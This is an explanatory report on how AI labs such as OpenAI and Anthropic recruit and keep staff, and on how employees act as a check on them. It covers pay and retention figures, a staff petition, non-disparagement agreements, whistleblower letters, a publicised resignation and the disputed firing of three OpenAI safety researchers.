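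By February 2016, OpenAI was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000. One candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares. He was close to accepting a pay cut of more than 60 per cent but worried about its size. Musk advised offering more. The mission seems to have allowed OpenAI to recruit researchers for much less than they could earn elsewhere, though some may also have wanted to work with Sutskever or expected OpenAI to become valuable.

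### Why researchers stay or move

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. In 2025 it estimated that 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. It also estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

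DeepMind kept almost as many of its people as Anthropic without making safety nearly as central to its public image, so Anthropic's reputation for safety may not explain its retention. Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay. Investors valued the company at about $60 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, so employees who left early gave up shares that were rising quickly. SignalFire's report is also an advertisement for its own data, which outsiders can't check.

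Individual moves have equally mixed explanations. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress, joined Anthropic. It also reports that OpenAI had refused or reduced funding for researchers outside its main work on language models, which would give people a reason other than safety to leave. In January 2026, several senior staff returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, the company Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2026) suggests that smaller labs suffer from having few products and may struggle to get enough chips.

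A July 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", gives some idea of how employees' views differ between labs. In it, lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026) compared an early count of signatures with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn.

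| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's rate was about three times OpenAI's. Anthropic may have hired more people who were worried about AI, or made employees more worried after they joined. Signing was also safer at Anthropic because the chief executive had signed. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of 1,134 signers were anonymous, which suggests that many employees saw some risk in giving their names.

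A better study would follow researchers who have offers from two labs. It would record the pay, computing power and job each lab offered. It would also ask for the researchers' reasons before they chose, because people who have already joined a lab have an incentive to say they did it for the mission.

### Customers, investors and politicians

OpenAI's leaders also thought about how the public would see the mission. In 2017, when they were considering a for-profit structure, Musk said it was "absolutely vital" that they "tell the story and not lose moral high ground", according to call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

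Investors do not seem to have minded OpenAI's charter. In March 2019, OpenAI announced that every investor and employee had to sign an agreement putting the charter first, even if this cost them some or all of their financial stake. Altman told Musk that he had tried out the new structure on potential investors and "they seem to like it". But the first investors could still earn up to 100 times their money, and Microsoft obtained its merger veto a few months later. These facts suggest that investors would tolerate a mission, but they do not show that the mission attracted them.

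The best evidence about customers is the rush to download Claude after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands. Those customers were responding to a public confrontation, and many may never have read Anthropic's policies. A survey of businesses that buy AI would be more useful, especially if it covered how much more they would pay for a model from a lab with stricter commitments.

Legislators have used labs' commitments in ways the labs may not have wanted. California's SB 53 made the voluntary safety framework a legal requirement. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five senators asked OpenAI about the computing power it had promised and whether it followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

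Safety talk wins AI labs legitimacy with some people but loses it with others. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI in October 2026, before Anthropic's planned public share sale. Other sceptics think labs talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

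### The price of criticising OpenAI

A mission that helps a lab recruit can also influence its decisions. If a lab hires people because they care about safety, those employees may protest, resign or disclose information when it breaks its word. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Meta, Google and Twitter all hired idealistic people to build safeguards. Google's Project Maven protest showed how much pressure such people can exert when they are numerous and hard to replace, though they also need to be able to speak.

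The departure agreements that Kelsey Piper revealed in May 2024 barred former OpenAI employees from criticising the company and from mentioning that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused, though he expected this to cost his family about 85 per cent of its wealth.

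Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Less than a week after the first report, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not hold them to the non-disparagement terms, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

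Kokotajlo's refusal was a costly signal, since someone who only wanted attention probably wouldn't risk most of their savings. It also helped change OpenAI's policy, although press coverage and other employees' anger probably mattered as much. The change was about who could speak, so its effect on safety decisions was indirect.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to punish staff who disclosed risks after other methods had failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer noted that the letter gave few details of what OpenAI had done wrong.

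Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, then wrote to the California senator Scott Wiener in support of an AI safety bill. They said OpenAI's objections to it "do not seem in good faith" (Fortune, 2024). The governor vetoed the bill, but Wiener's next one became SB 53, which protects employees who report violations. In April 2025, former employees also asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI's restructuring, which they called a "palpable threat" to its mission (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The attorneys general of California and Delaware later insisted that the non-profit stay in charge. They were already examining the plan, so it is unclear how much the former employees influenced the outcome.

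### A resignation that reached Congress

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and gave up his equity. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, but the Republican leaders showed little sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had only four session days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of the people who make them.

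While still working for Anthropic, two of Coxon's former colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. This is some evidence that Anthropic's employees can say alarming things in public. It is weaker evidence that they can criticise a particular decision, because the company's leaders also say that AI is dangerous.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

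The clearest recent dispute over whether staff can act as a check on a lab began around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked for an independent review.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not describe them publicly (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

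The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and in separate posts.

| Researcher | Reason or work at issue | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said it was how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
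| Wang | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
| Balesni | He had shared material while working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor | He had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details |

The reasons attributed to OpenAI come from Korbak and Wang, and the company has not confirmed them. All three researchers denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

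OpenAI may have had good grounds. A company investigating a serious security failure has to control sensitive information, and sincere concern about safety doesn't entitle anyone to break the rules. OpenAI may also have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing evidence about former employees. But if Korbak and colleagues are right that the policies were unclear and still changing, other staff can't easily tell what is safe to do and might avoid outside evaluators, even if OpenAI didn't mean to discourage this.

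The written policies from that summer would help settle the dispute, as would evidence of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by employees outside the safety team. If OpenAI punished a product manager less severely for mishandling equally sensitive information, that would support Balesni's explanation.

OpenAI had already had a similar dispute in January 2026, when it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". These two disputed cases could make employees more cautious, though they don't establish a pattern.

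In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to honour Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission, and ended with the words "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Employees had used the same slogan in November 2023 to demand Altman's return. Now three of his former employees were using it to criticise the company, which shows that leaders don't fully control the symbols they use to unite their staff.

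### How the internal check can fail

Employees who believe in their lab's mission may trust the lab too readily. If they accept the argument that it should stay at the frontier of AI development, they can see each risky launch as necessary to prevent something worse. They may be right, but the same reasoning would justify staying at the lab through almost any decision. Such trust matters partly because labs use employees' judgement as safety evidence, as Anthropic did with its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

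Equity makes criticism more expensive. Suppose an employee has shares worth $E$ and thinks there is a probability $p$ that speaking out will cost them all of those shares. The expected loss is

$pE$

so an employee with $2 million in shares and a 30 per cent chance of losing them faces an expected loss of $600,000. If the lab's value triples, so does that figure. Even if the lab never threatens anyone's shares, criticism that delays a profitable launch could lower their value. A lab's commercial success can therefore weaken its internal critics just as its models become more dangerous.

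The people most willing to object may leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, those who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its strongest critics. If 40 of a lab's 100 researchers would oppose a reckless launch and 20 of them resign, the share of opponents falls from 40 to 25 per cent. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left.

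OpenAI also dissolved several teams whose members might have acted as a check. The Next Web lists the superalignment team in May 2024, the AGI Readiness team that October after its leader resigned, and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. OpenAI had created the Mission Alignment team to promote the company's mission. It moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made their leader its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

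A team's work can continue after the team is dissolved. When the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, OpenAI denied disbanding it and said its research leaders all reported to the head of safety (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Safety researchers might have more influence if they work alongside the people who build the models. But it is easier for a separate team to object as a group than for seven people in different departments, who would have to find one another first.

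Some people gain influence over a lab by leaving it. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's work on aligning language models until 2021, and in September 2026 he returned as a director of its non-profit. That role gave him formal authority over the company, which he never had as an employee.
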